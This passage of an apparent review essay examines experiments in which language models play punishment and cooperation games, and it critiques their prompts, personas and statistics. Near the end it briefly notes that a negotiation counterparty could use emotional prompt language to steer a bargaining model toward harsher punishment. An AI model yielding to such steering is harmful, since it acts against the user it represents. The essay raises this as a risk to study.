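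The personas, however, almost guaranteed that punishers would return more. Each persona prompt stated the character's "cooperation tendency" and asked how they balanced trust and fairness against their own payoff. The same description influenced both whether the character punished and how much they returned. Cross and colleagues reasonably see this as the model portraying stable social traits, but the researchers had put those traits in the prompt.

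They counted an agent design as validated if its effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as the human one. This is a lenient standard when researchers can run hundreds of simulations. The human newcomers favoured punishers by about 16 percentage points, compared with 9 for the simulated ones. The amounts people sent to punishers also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 37 points compared with 13 for the agents.

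Cross and colleagues then used the agents to test a condition that was not in the original experiment. They told some observers that the newcomer would learn whether they had punished, and others that their decision would stay private. When the decision was public, 64.8% of observers punished, compared with 48.9% when it was private.

Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference to concern for reputation, and the punishment that remained in private to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness. The reputation explanation is fairly well supported as a description of the simulated characters, since the observers used the same agent design in both conditions and punished more when they expected the newcomer to find out. Even a selfish observer could profit from punishing in public. Newcomers with $10 to spend sent punishers about 90 cents more than non-punishers, which the experimenter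 tripled to $2.70. An observer who kept all of it would gain 70 cents after the $2 fee for punishing.

The 48.9% is much harder to interpret. Without personas, GPT-4o punished every time, so the lower figure depends on which characters the researchers invented. Presumably, adding charity directors would raise it and adding executives would lower it. It can't measure how much people, or GPT-4o itself, care about fairness when nobody is watching. Cross and colleagues present both rates as predictions about people and recommend testing them in a human experiment.

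The difference between public and private punishment may not come from reasoning about reputation either. Psychologists have often found that people are more generous when watched, and GPT-4o could have learned this from their papers. To check, researchers could make punishment public but give the newcomer no money to send. A model reasoning about the benefits of a good reputation should then punish less, while one that only associates being watched with good behaviour might not.

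### A strong norm or an ignored price

DeepSeek-V3's willingness to pay 9 points could mean that it gives fairness great weight, or that it gives its own points hardly any. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict punishment at every fee. The equal splits don't help, since a model with no unfairness to punish will accept them whatever the fee. A simple check would be to offer the model a choice between 10 points and 1 point, with no other players. If it chose 10, the number of points would at least affect its choice when nothing else was at stake.

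Researchers could also vary how many points the divider loses for a given fee. In Liu and colleagues' game, punishment always takes everything the divider has. If a model would still pay 9 points to take away just one, it would probably be responding to the word "punish" rather than to the punishment's effect.

Models do respond to such prices in some games. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* attributes a fall in cooperation in a public goods game to the cost of imposing sanctions, not to the prompt's name for them. Neither a strong norm nor indifference to points would explain why GPT-3.5 punished more as the fee rose.

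Cross and colleagues kept the fee at $2 throughout, so their experiment can't show whether observers would pay more for a good reputation than for fairness alone. Varying both the fee and the audience would give a clearer answer. An observer who punished only for reputation would pay up to some limit in public and nothing in private. One who cared only about fairness would have the same limit in both, and one who ignored the fee would have no limit in either.

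## Punishment inside groups that play repeatedly

When the same players meet again, a player who was fined may contribute more, fine somebody in return or, in some experiments, leave for another group. Fines usually raise contributions among people, but among language models they have mostly done little or made things worse. Some small models fined the most generous members of their group.

### One round with fines

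Suppose the four players in Herrmann and colleagues' game each have 20 tokens and contribute 14, 11, 10 and 8. Each player then receives 17.2 tokens from the pot, 0.4 for each of the 43 contributed.

| Player | Contributed | Kept | Earnings before fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 6 | 23.2 |
| B | 11 | 9 | 26.2 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 27.2 |
| D | 8 | 12 | 29.2 |

D gave the least and earned the most. The players now see these contributions and can fine one another, spending one token for every three they remove. If C spends two tokens on fining D, C ends with 25.2 and D with 23.2, the same as A. If C instead spends them on fining A, who gave the most, A drops to 17.2, by far the lowest total.

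Either fine costs the group eight tokens, because C pays two and the target loses six. Each extra token contributed to the pot pays out 1.6 tokens in total, a net gain to the group of 0.6. Fining D therefore benefits the group only if it raises contributions in later rounds by a total of at least 14 tokens.

### Choosing a group that allows fines

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, each copy chose to join either a group whose members could fine and reward one another or a group without sanctions. The researchers multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members.

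Each agent had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and another 20 that members of the sanctioning group could use to reward or fine each other. A reward cost one token and gave the recipient one, while a fine cost one and took three from the recipient. Everyone earned 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything and nobody imposed fines, and 40 if nobody contributed. The program reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could retaliate against a specific agent in later rounds.

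The table compares the models with people in a similar 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Its last column is an estimate based on the models' reported earnings. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so average earnings equal 40 tokens, plus 0.6 for each token contributed, minus 4 for each token spent on fines.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Fines per reward | Tokens each agent spent on fines per round (estimate) |
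|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 2.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 0.5 |
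| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 0.9 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns of behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became more cooperative as the game went on. o1-mini became less cooperative until it contributed nothing. o3-mini at low and medium reasoning hardly changed and usually contributed about 10 tokens, regardless of what had happened before. o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning switched between cooperating and free-riding.

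People gave more fines than rewards, while every model did the opposite. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt that the models understand deterrence, but the ratio also depends on how many rewards a model gives. Llama-3.3-70B gave about 17 rewards for every fine, yet it seems to have spent slightly more on fines than o1-mini, whose ratio was ten times higher, though o1-mini also spent less time in the group where it could impose fines. GPT-4o fined almost nobody and earned the most, at 48.1 tokens a round. Llama-3.3-70B contributed five tokens more per round than GPT-4o but earned 46.8.

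The models may also have had few free riders to fine. Late in one game, a Llama agent explained that it would reward the full contributors and might punish the others, if there were any. The models may also have wanted to avoid retaliation. When GPT-4o sorted the agents' explanations by type, 31% of those that the four cooperative models gave for their fines and rewards mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. But these stated reasons may not have produced the choices.

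The threat of fines doesn't seem to have sustained Llama's cooperation. It contributed 94% of its tokens in a single run where a fine removed only one token, and 92% in another single run where a fine cost three tokens to impose. GPT-4o-mini agents contributed three-quarters of their tokens, although they often chose the group without sanctions.

One o1-mini agent left the sanctioning group because it was fined. It had joined in the first round and contributed 10 tokens, but the other members fined it so heavily that it finished the round about 11 tokens down. In the next round it moved to the other group and contributed nothing, and it later cited the fines as its reason for staying there. Fines can't reform a free rider who can leave the group, although in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment people moved towards the group with sanctions over time.

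### Did reasoning cause the free-riding?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation. They count an agent as a free rider in any round where it contributes five tokens or fewer. By that definition, o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%, while the four models without reasoning training never did.

The o3-mini results fit this pattern less well. It free-rode 7% of the time at low reasoning, never at medium and 30% of the time at high. At medium it also always chose the group with sanctions, and at high its average contribution was only about a token below GPT-4o's. The free-riding therefore came mainly from the two o1 models, which differ from GPT-4o and Llama in more than their reasoning. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning also come from a single run each, because the models were expensive. All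 the runs date from early 2025, so the models are now old.

### Rules the agents write themselves

A model that rarely fines others might still support a rule requiring everyone to do it. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, had six copies of GPT-OSS-120B play a 40-round public goods game in which a token spent on punishment again removed three. Every ten rounds, the program eliminated the poorest player. In one condition, the agents could propose rules and vote on them. In another, they had to play under the best set of rules that an automated search had found in advance.

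The search settled on three rules: each agent should contribute everything, announce that it would do so, and spend one token on fining a player who had contributed less. These rules produced a better outcome than the agents' own, which tended to set minimum contributions or appeal to fairness. Across 30 runs, no agent proposed that players pay to punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues attribute this to a self-governing group's reluctance to punish its own members.

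The evidence does not fully support that explanation. Only ten of the 30 runs were public goods games, and the others involved gathering resources on a grid or trading. The agents also proposed a 5% penalty for contributing too little, so they did not object to all punishment. They avoided the kind that an individual has to pay for, and they had a selfish reason to do so, since spending tokens brought them closer to elimination.

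The rules found by the search also failed when the researchers lowered the multiplier so far that contributing destroyed value. The agents still had to contribute everything and fine anyone who refused, and they did worse than agents with no rules.

### When fines lower contributions

In the experiment on groups, the agents chose whether to play with fines. Teo, in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, instead compared games with and without a fining stage. The models were six versions of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with the same payoffs as in the example above.

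In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, fines raised last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Models of every size contributed less with fines than without them. The table also shows how many more punishment points a player received for each extra token contributed. A positive number means that higher contributors received heavier fines.

| Parameters | Last-round contribution, no fines | Last-round contribution, with fines | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed, all rounds | Extra punishment per token contributed, round 1 |
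|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The contrast with people arises partly because, without fines, people's contributions fall steadily over the ten rounds, and fines help to prevent this. The models' contributions generally stayed level or rose without fines, so there was no decline to prevent. A slight drop has also been seen among people, in Herrmann and colleagues' results from Athens.

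A more serious problem is that the models may not have known, when they contributed, that the others could fine them. Teo states that an appendix reproduces every prompt exactly, and none of the prompts there for the contribution decision mentions fines. If the models received these prompts, the threat of a fine could not have raised contributions. At most, a model might have noticed that it had earned less than expected in earlier rounds. The experiment would then provide little evidence about whether models respond to deterrence.

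*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models in nearly the same game, the largest of which also had 32 billion parameters. Fines lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible, by as much as 53% of the endowment. The more a model spent on fines, the more its contributions tended to fall (a rank correlation of −0.84). Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never fined anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

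Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of models react to punishment in the opposite way to human groups. The correlation is suggestive, but it compares models rather than individual players. If a group of models fined its most generous members heavily, contributing less would be a sensible and quite human reaction.

Fines can also cancel out the benefit of higher contributions. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 play a ten-round game with fines together. When the players could send each other one-word messages, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the endowment, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the drop to exploitation and punishment of players who had signalled cooperation. Exploitation alone can't explain it, because a free rider's gain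 offsets the others' loss and higher contributions make the group richer. Most of the drop must therefore have come from fines.

Some of those fines may have been for trivial shortfalls. In a related game, a DeepSeek-V3 agent fined a player for contributing 10 tokens when the others had contributed between 12 and 15, and described the fine as "a worthwhile investment". DeepSeek-V3 was similarly strict in Liu and colleagues' third-party game.

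### Renaming the fine

Teo also tested whether the word "punishment" caused the lower contributions. Four versions of the game had identical payoffs but called the fine a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or a "punishment". The figures above come from the "deduction" version. The next table shows last-round contributions for the four model sizes tested.

| Parameters | No fines | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
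|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

The harshest label, "punishment", didn't consistently lower contributions. It produced the highest contributions of the four labels at three of the sizes and the lowest at the fourth. Teo therefore attributes the lower contributions to the cost of the fine.

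But the fine's name affected contributions. The 14-billion model contributed 10.7 tokens when the fine was called a "punishment" and 5.9 when it was called "points", a larger difference than that between no fines and a "deduction". With a "fee", the 7-billion model contributed slightly more than it did without fines. If only the cost mattered, all four labels would have produced the same result, since the cost never changed. Some of the variation may be chance, but then the smaller effect of introducing fines could be chance too.

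### Hostility or misunderstanding?

The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters fined high contributors more heavily than low ones. Teo compares this with antisocial punishment in humans, though Teo's measure differs slightly because it doesn't account for whether the target gave more than the punisher.

Most hostile motives don't explain this pattern well. An envious player would fine the lowest contributors, because they earn the most. A purely spiteful player would have no reason to prefer one target over another, since fining any of them costs the same. Revenge probably explains much of this behaviour among people, but Teo found almost no relationship between the fines a model received in one round and those it imposed in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12).

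The test for revenge is weak, however, because the printed prompts for deciding whom to fine show only what each player contributed in the current round. They don't show whether anyone fined the model earlier, so it had no information on which to base revenge. The first round is better evidence. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models already targeted high contributors then, which can't have been revenge because nobody had been fined yet. The 7-billion-parameter model fined low contributors more in that round, so Teo's description of the behaviour as a reflex present from the start fits only two of the three models.

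Resentment of people who make others look bad could still be the cause, but a misunderstanding is more likely. The prompt for the fining decision doesn't explain what the pot is for or who benefits from it. It lists three members, their contributions and the price of a fine, and the model has to give each member a number from 0 to 10. A model would end up punishing generosity if it tended to write larger numbers next to larger numbers, or if it mistook the points for a score and gave the most to the best contributors.

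The largest model's behaviour also supports this explanation. In a separate test, Teo told models what the other players would contribute and asked how much they would contribute themselves. The 32-billion model raised its contribution by about half a token or more for each extra token from the others, much as many people do, while the 1.5-billion model barely reacted. The 32-billion model, which followed the logic of the game more closely, was also the one that fined low contributors. Teo also reports that the models' choice of targets changed substantially when the fine had a different name, which would be odd if they disliked generous players.

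A few changes to the prompt could settle the question. The experimenter could restate the rules and ask the model who had earned the most before letting it impose fines. The prompt could also list what each player had kept instead of what they had contributed. A model that was just matching larger fines to larger numbers would then fine the free riders, while one that was punishing generosity would still fine the contributors. Replacing the fine with a reward would also help, because a model that gives high contributors both larger fines and larger rewards is probably not punishing them for their generosity.

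Teo's program also recorded zero punishment whenever it couldn't find a number in a reply, so the true amount of punishment may be higher than reported. If these failures were spread evenly, they would make the pattern look weaker than it was but would not reverse it.

### Societies of agents over generations

Earlier experiments tested whether punishment helps cooperation spread when successful agents pass on their strategies. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used the donor game, in which one player can give some of their resources to another, who receives twice the amount given. Everyone becomes richer if everyone gives, but each donor is better off keeping everything unless a reputation for generosity brings gifts later. Donors could see how the recipient had treated their previous partner, and how that partner had treated someone else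 before that.

Twelve copies of one model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o) played 12 rounds of a donor game, and no two agents met more than once. The richest six survived, and six new agents joined them after reading the survivors' strategies and writing their own. This continued for ten generations. In one version, a donor could also spend resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's resources.

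The option to punish made the Claude societies considerably richer on average and the Gemini societies much poorer, while GPT-4o's changed little. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude could use costly punishment to its advantage and that Gemini punished too much.

Gemini's result is easy to understand, since every punishment destroys resources. Claude's is harder to explain, because its agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, a handful across all five runs. They may have behaved better because they knew from the prompt that others could punish them. But Claude's results varied widely from run to run even without punishment. Cooperation developed in the three runs where first-generation agents gave away at least half of their resources on average, and failed in the two where they gave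 slightly less. With only five runs per condition, a few generous first generations could account for much of the improvement.

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, told agents when to punish instead of letting them decide. Eight copies of Llama-3-70B played the diner's dilemma, in which people who have agreed to split the bill choose between a cheap meal and an expensive one. Some agents were told to always order the cheap meal and punish anyone who didn't. "Moralists" also punished those who failed to punish, "easy-going" agents ordered the cheap meal without punishing anyone, and "reluctant cooperators" ordered the expensive meal until someone punished them.

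After each meal, agents could copy another agent's strategy, and were more likely to do so if that agent was doing better. Under the study's settings, an agent that trailed another by two points would copy it 88% of the time. When the prompt didn't specify what a punisher would lose, the reluctant cooperators took over. When punishing took one point from the punisher and three or six from the target, strategies that included punishment won.

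Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran only six simulations of ten rounds each, and they call the results preliminary. The agents followed their assigned strategies every time, but a formula determined which strategies spread. The simulations therefore show that Llama-3-70B can carry out an instruction to punish, and that punishment can succeed under this formula if the target loses enough. They can't show whether the model would have punished without being told to.

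## How reasoning, emotion and assigned personality change punishment

Researchers can change how often a model punishes, without telling it to punish or changing the rules of the game, by letting it reason before it answers, inducing an emotion, or assigning it a personality. All three can have large effects on a model's choices, though often not the effects that similar differences between people would suggest.

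### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado compared models that answer directly with counterparts that reason first. They began with four pairs and later added a fifth, Qwen3-30B. The Qwen3-30B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet pairs each consist of one model with its thinking mode off and on. Each of the other three pairs consists of two separate models from the same company, which may differ in more than reasoning.

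In all 15 comparisons across the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the reasoning version of a model gave less or cooperated less often than the non-reasoning version. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of prisoner's dilemmas, and its reasoning counterpart o1 in 16%. With reasoning, Qwen3-30B went from always cooperating to never cooperating, while Claude's cooperation rate fell only from 100% to 96%.

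The three punishment games gave less uniform results. In the ultimatum game, the model named the lowest offer it would accept out of 100 points. In the second-party punishment game, the model was the victim. The model and a partner each started with 100 points and could give the other 50, which the experimenter doubled. In the scenario, the model had given 50 and its partner nothing, which left the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model could then pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. In the third-party game, it could pay the same price to fine a player who had taken points from someone else.

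| Models, without → with reasoning | Lowest offer accepted | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
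| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

Li and Shirado found that reasoning consistently reduced norm enforcement only in the second-party game. Their abstract omits this limit, but they acknowledge it later in the paper. In the third-party game, three model pairs punished less with reasoning, and the other two already had punishment rates so close to 100% that they had little room to punish more. The cleanest comparison comes from the two models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Switching it on cut Qwen3-30B's third-party punishment by 41 percentage points but left Claude's almost unchanged.

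The second- and third-party games differ in the offense as well as the victim. In the second-party game, the partner only failed to give, whereas in the third-party game, the offender took points from another player and destroyed some in the process. This may be why GPT-4o rarely punished in the second-party game and almost always did in the third-party game.

### A suppressed norm or a calculation

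Li and Shirado compare their results to a 2012 experiment in which people who decided quickly contributed more to a public good than people who took their time. On this view, people's first impulse is to follow a social norm, and reflection suppresses it. Later experiments with people have had mixed results. The 2012 experiment also studied giving rather than punishment.

Li and Shirado suggest in their preprint that models might have come to behave this way because training as an assistant rewards cooperative answers, while reasoning techniques partly come from programs built to win zero-sum games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. But a zero-sum outlook should make models punish more, because giving up 6 points to remove 30 from a rival improves a player's relative position by 24.

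Another explanation is that reasoning makes a model treat the prompt as an exam question whose correct answer is the choice that earns the most points. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason in five steps about a public goods game, the last step in one example was to account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest, although the prompt hadn't set that goal.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that models with thinking enabled tend to maximise expected gains without being told to. When Qwen3-4B had to choose between a certain sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout overtook the certain sum. No other person was involved, so this can't show that a reasoning model ignores fairness when its choice affects somebody else.

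The punishment results don't fit pure payoff maximisation, since a model that only maximised its own points would never pay to fine another player. o1 did so in 59% of third-party trials. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, but in all 100 trials it fined the player who took points. Its minimum offer in the ultimatum game was also more than twice DeepSeek-V3's.

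All five reasoning models punished more often in the third-party game, where they could fine someone who had wronged a stranger, than in the game where they could fine their own partner. The prompts said that future interaction was uncertain, so a calculating player might punish in the hope of better treatment later, but that would be a stronger reason to fine one's own partner.

The idea that reasoning simply suppresses a norm doesn't fit DeepSeek-R1 either, since its demands in the ultimatum game went up. Reasoning may instead change which actions a model treats as offences. If its reasoning favours keeping one's points, a model may be less likely to fine a partner for doing so, but it could still punish someone for taking points from others. Researchers could test this by swapping the stories, so that in one game another player takes points from the model, and in the other the model sees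 somebody else refuse to give points.

Varying the price of punishment would also help, because a pure maximiser would refuse to pay even one point, whereas a model with a weakened norm should still punish when the fee is low. In Liu and colleagues' third-party game, o3-mini punished less as the fee rose but still punished most unfair splits at the highest fee. This looks more like a norm weighed against a cost, but the loaded wording of the prompt may have encouraged the punishment.

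Li and Shirado tested reasoning most directly by having GPT-4o write out its steps or reconsider its first answer, but they did this only in the public goods game, where reconsidering reduced cooperation by 57.7%. They did not test whether the same instructions would reduce punishment. The fine was always Option A, and Li and Shirado acknowledge that a preference for an option's position could affect the results. They recommend randomising the order.

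The models in this experiment are now old. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma without costly punishment. Some models kept cooperating in the last round, when defection could no longer bring retaliation, while others systematically defected. These results also count against the idea that reasoning leads every model to the same selfish answer.

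De Melo and colleagues also gave the models a "harmony game", in which cooperating always earns a player more. The newer models cooperated almost every time, while Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did so less reliably. Some of the older models' choices therefore reflected a poor grasp of the payoffs rather than a social norm. They warn that the two generations also differ in scale, training data and safety training, so reasoning may not have caused the improvement.

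Like *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Li and Shirado found that groups of reasoning models cooperated less in repeated games, but players in Li and Shirado's games could not impose fines.

### Sadness and disgust before an unfair offer

Liu and colleagues asked models to report an emotion about the split they were judging. Tak and colleagues induced an emotion unrelated to the offer, as psychologists do when they show people a sad film before an experiment. They then had the model accept or reject 47 unfair splits, covering every whole-dollar offer from $1 to just under half of each total from $5 to $15.

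The researchers induced emotions in two ways. In the first, they described an emotional character or situation in the prompt and had the model simulate the feeling. In the second, they didn't mention the emotion in the prompt, but added a pattern of numbers associated with it to the numbers that the network passes from layer to layer as it processes text.

In the human studies that Tak and colleagues use for comparison, responders rejected unfair offers more often when they were sad than when they were happy or in a neutral mood. Disgust also made rejection more common. Whether an emotion makes people want to withdraw from a situation predicted rejection better than whether the emotion is negative.

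Qwen3-4B rejected more unfair offers under both sadness and disgust, as people do. So did most of the other models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The main exception was the instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B, whose shifts were weaker or went in the opposite direction. Tak and colleagues report the changes as standardised effects, which measure a shift relative to the spread of the answers, so a model and a person who shift in the same direction can still reject different shares of offers.

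The experiment included no fair offers, so it couldn't show whether sadness made the model reject unfair offers in particular or simply made the word "reject" more likely. In the second case, the model would also have turned down more equal splits, so including a few equal and generous offers would have settled the question for the ultimatum game. Sadness also made the thinking models give away more in the dictator game, so general negativity can't explain all the results.

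Tak and colleagues suggest that the ultimatum results may be so consistent because the game is widely studied and the models' training data covers emotion's effects on it well. A model could then infer what a sad responder is supposed to do. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation for emotions induced through the prompt. The models usually kept a neutral tone and reasoned that because they felt a certain way, they should choose a certain option.

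This can produce exaggerated behaviour. When the prompt induced even mild fear, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however favourable the odds. Changing the network's internal numbers produced more gradual and human-like shifts, but less reliably. The model's reasoning also became emotional in tone, which is harder to explain as deliberately following an instruction. But the added numbers could represent what the model has learned about how sad people write and act, so they don't show that the model feels sad.

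Familiarity with the literature can't be the whole explanation either, because models failed to reproduce some very well-known findings. People usually demand more money to sell an object they own than they would pay to buy it, but all the models tested did the reverse. However, a prompt about the price of a mug is harder to recognize as a famous experiment than one in which a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. Researchers could separate recall from a more general effect by putting the ultimatum game in an unfamiliar setting, or by inducing emotions whose effects on the game nobody has published.

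Tak and colleagues found that models reproduced the human effects of emotion more faithfully with thinking enabled, which also complicates the view that reasoning suppresses social impulses. When thinking models were given descriptions of negligence and other wrongdoing, adding anger to their internal numbers tended to make them recommend harsher punishment. Turning thinking off weakened or removed this effect in some models and reversed it in others. Reasoning seems to give a model more opportunity to infer what an emotion implies.

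The emotions another player shows can also affect how models play. De Melo and colleagues showed models a picture of their opponent's face after every round. Some opponents smiled after mutual cooperation and looked regretful after exploiting the model, while others did the opposite. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated more with the first kind. The newer reasoning models relied mainly on the opponent's moves and reputation, and used the faces more selectively. This doesn't contradict Tak and colleagues, because a face is weak evidence about an opponent whose moves are already visible.

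### Five levels of selfishness

Psychologists use the "dark factor" of personality, or D, to describe a general tendency to put oneself first at other people's expense. Traits such as narcissism and psychopathy share this tendency. Hilbig and Thielmann (2025), in *Toward a (more) parsimonious account of the link between ‘dark’ personality*, found that D predicted antisocial behaviour in every economic game they studied, and that individual dark traits added little to the prediction.

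In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) assigned five levels of D to 17 open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi. At level 1, the prompt described the model as someone who rarely harmed others and put fairness before personal gain. At level 5, it described someone who ruthlessly pursued their own interests and might even enjoy other people's suffering. The researchers collected more than 400,000 decisions and compared them with Hilbig and Thielmann's data on 4,166 people, whose D scores came from questionnaires.

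The game was a simplified ultimatum game with €40. Proposers chose either to split the money equally or to keep €32 and offer €8. All responders received the €8 offer.

Models offered the equal split 91% of the time at level 1, 77% at level 2, 42% at level 3 and 17% at level 5. Among people, the rate fell from 90% in the lowest-scoring group to 34% in the highest. The models' drop was 34% larger. Ferraz and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are oversensitive to descriptions of personality.

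That comparison depends on whether the five descriptions match the five groups of people. Few people who score high on a questionnaire would describe themselves as ruthless, and a milder description of level 5 might have produced a smaller drop. The proposer prompt also showed the models which choice went with which personality, because it included a sample answer in which a player with a low score chose an equal split out of fairness.

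Ferraz and colleagues also report that models offered equal splits less often than people overall, 53% against 81%. This gap is weak evidence about the models' own tendencies. The researchers assigned the models each level equally often, but most people in the sample must have had low scores, because their overall rate was much closer to the lowest-scoring group's than to the highest-scoring group's.

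Human acceptance of the €8 offer was 76 percentage points lower in the group with the highest D scores than in the group with the lowest. The model responders behaved very differently, accepting 69% of the time at level 1, 92% at level 3 and 75% at level 5.

(The paper contradicts itself about the human responders. Its introduction and conclusion state that people with high scores accept unfair offers more readily, but its abstract and results state the opposite. The reported odds ratio of 0.40 for accepting means that higher scores went with *more* rejection.)

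The human result suggests that people don't always reject offers to defend fairness. Those most inclined to put themselves first were the most likely to give up €8 so that the proposer lost €32. Retaliation or spite could explain this better than a concern for fair shares. Ferraz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people with high D scores also punished strongly when retaliation was free.

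The models may simply have followed the character descriptions they were given. A level 1 character who puts fairness before gain has a reason to reject €8, and a level 3 character who acts selfishly when it seems rational has a reason to accept it. At level 5, ruthless self-interest favours accepting, but enjoying others' suffering favours rejecting, which could explain the lower acceptance rate there. Unlike these descriptions, people's answers to a questionnaire don't tell them how to behave.

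Ferraz and colleagues suggest that personality affects proposers more than responders because it is less obvious what proposers should do, while a responder knows the payoff from each answer. But human responders knew this too, and their choices still varied strongly with D. Ferraz and colleagues see the models' behaviour as a response to prompts rather than the result of real motives.

On average, models accepted 80% of the unfair offers and people accepted 81%, but the averages match only by coincidence. Five models accepted every offer at every level, and Llama 2 Uncensored 7B accepted only about 20%. Qwen2.5 accepted much less often as D rose, so some models can reproduce the direction of the human pattern. Changing the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 made little difference to most models.

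Another assigned trait, openness to experience, has moved responders in the opposite direction from people. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) compared models with a human study in which people who were more agreeable or more open to experience were more likely to accept unfair offers. Prompting for agreeableness made models accept these offers more often, but prompting for openness made all of them accept less often.

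### Steering and fixed dispositions

These models' punishment rates change with the prompt and settings. In the same game, Qwen3-30B's third-party punishment rate was 100% or 59%, depending on whether its thinking mode was on.

A model that is easy to steer may still have tendencies of its own, just as a person who can play a villain on request still has a character. *Behind the Screen* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored low on a dark-factor questionnaire by default, and higher when assigned an antagonistic personality. Role-play experiments like this mostly measure how far an assigned personality shifts a model from its default.

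Differences between models that persist under the same instruction are better evidence of a disposition. Dolphin 3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek 1.5B still offered the equal split at least half the time when Ferraz and colleagues told them to be ruthless. Gemma 3 1B offered it less than half the time even when told to be fair, and in only 2% of its decisions overall. However, the equal split was always Option A, so a model's tendency to pick one letter could look like generosity or selfishness. Until someone repeats the experiment with the options in random order, these differences can't be attributed to generosity.

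A model's default behavior is also hard to observe, because a model always needs some prompt. Ferraz and colleagues' supposedly neutral proposer prompt told models to consider only the expected payoff and the chance of acceptance, which rules out generosity. The corresponding responder prompt, as printed, asks for a proposed split instead of a decision to accept or reject one. Neither prompt can show how a model without special instructions would respond to an unfair offer.

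When a model bargains on a user's behalf, how easily it can be steered may matter more than how it behaves by default. The other side writes part of the model's input, so they could try to change its behaviour with emotional language. Tak and colleagues warn that someone could use such prompts to push a model towards harsher punishment without changing the evidence.

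## Destroying another player's earnings for no gain

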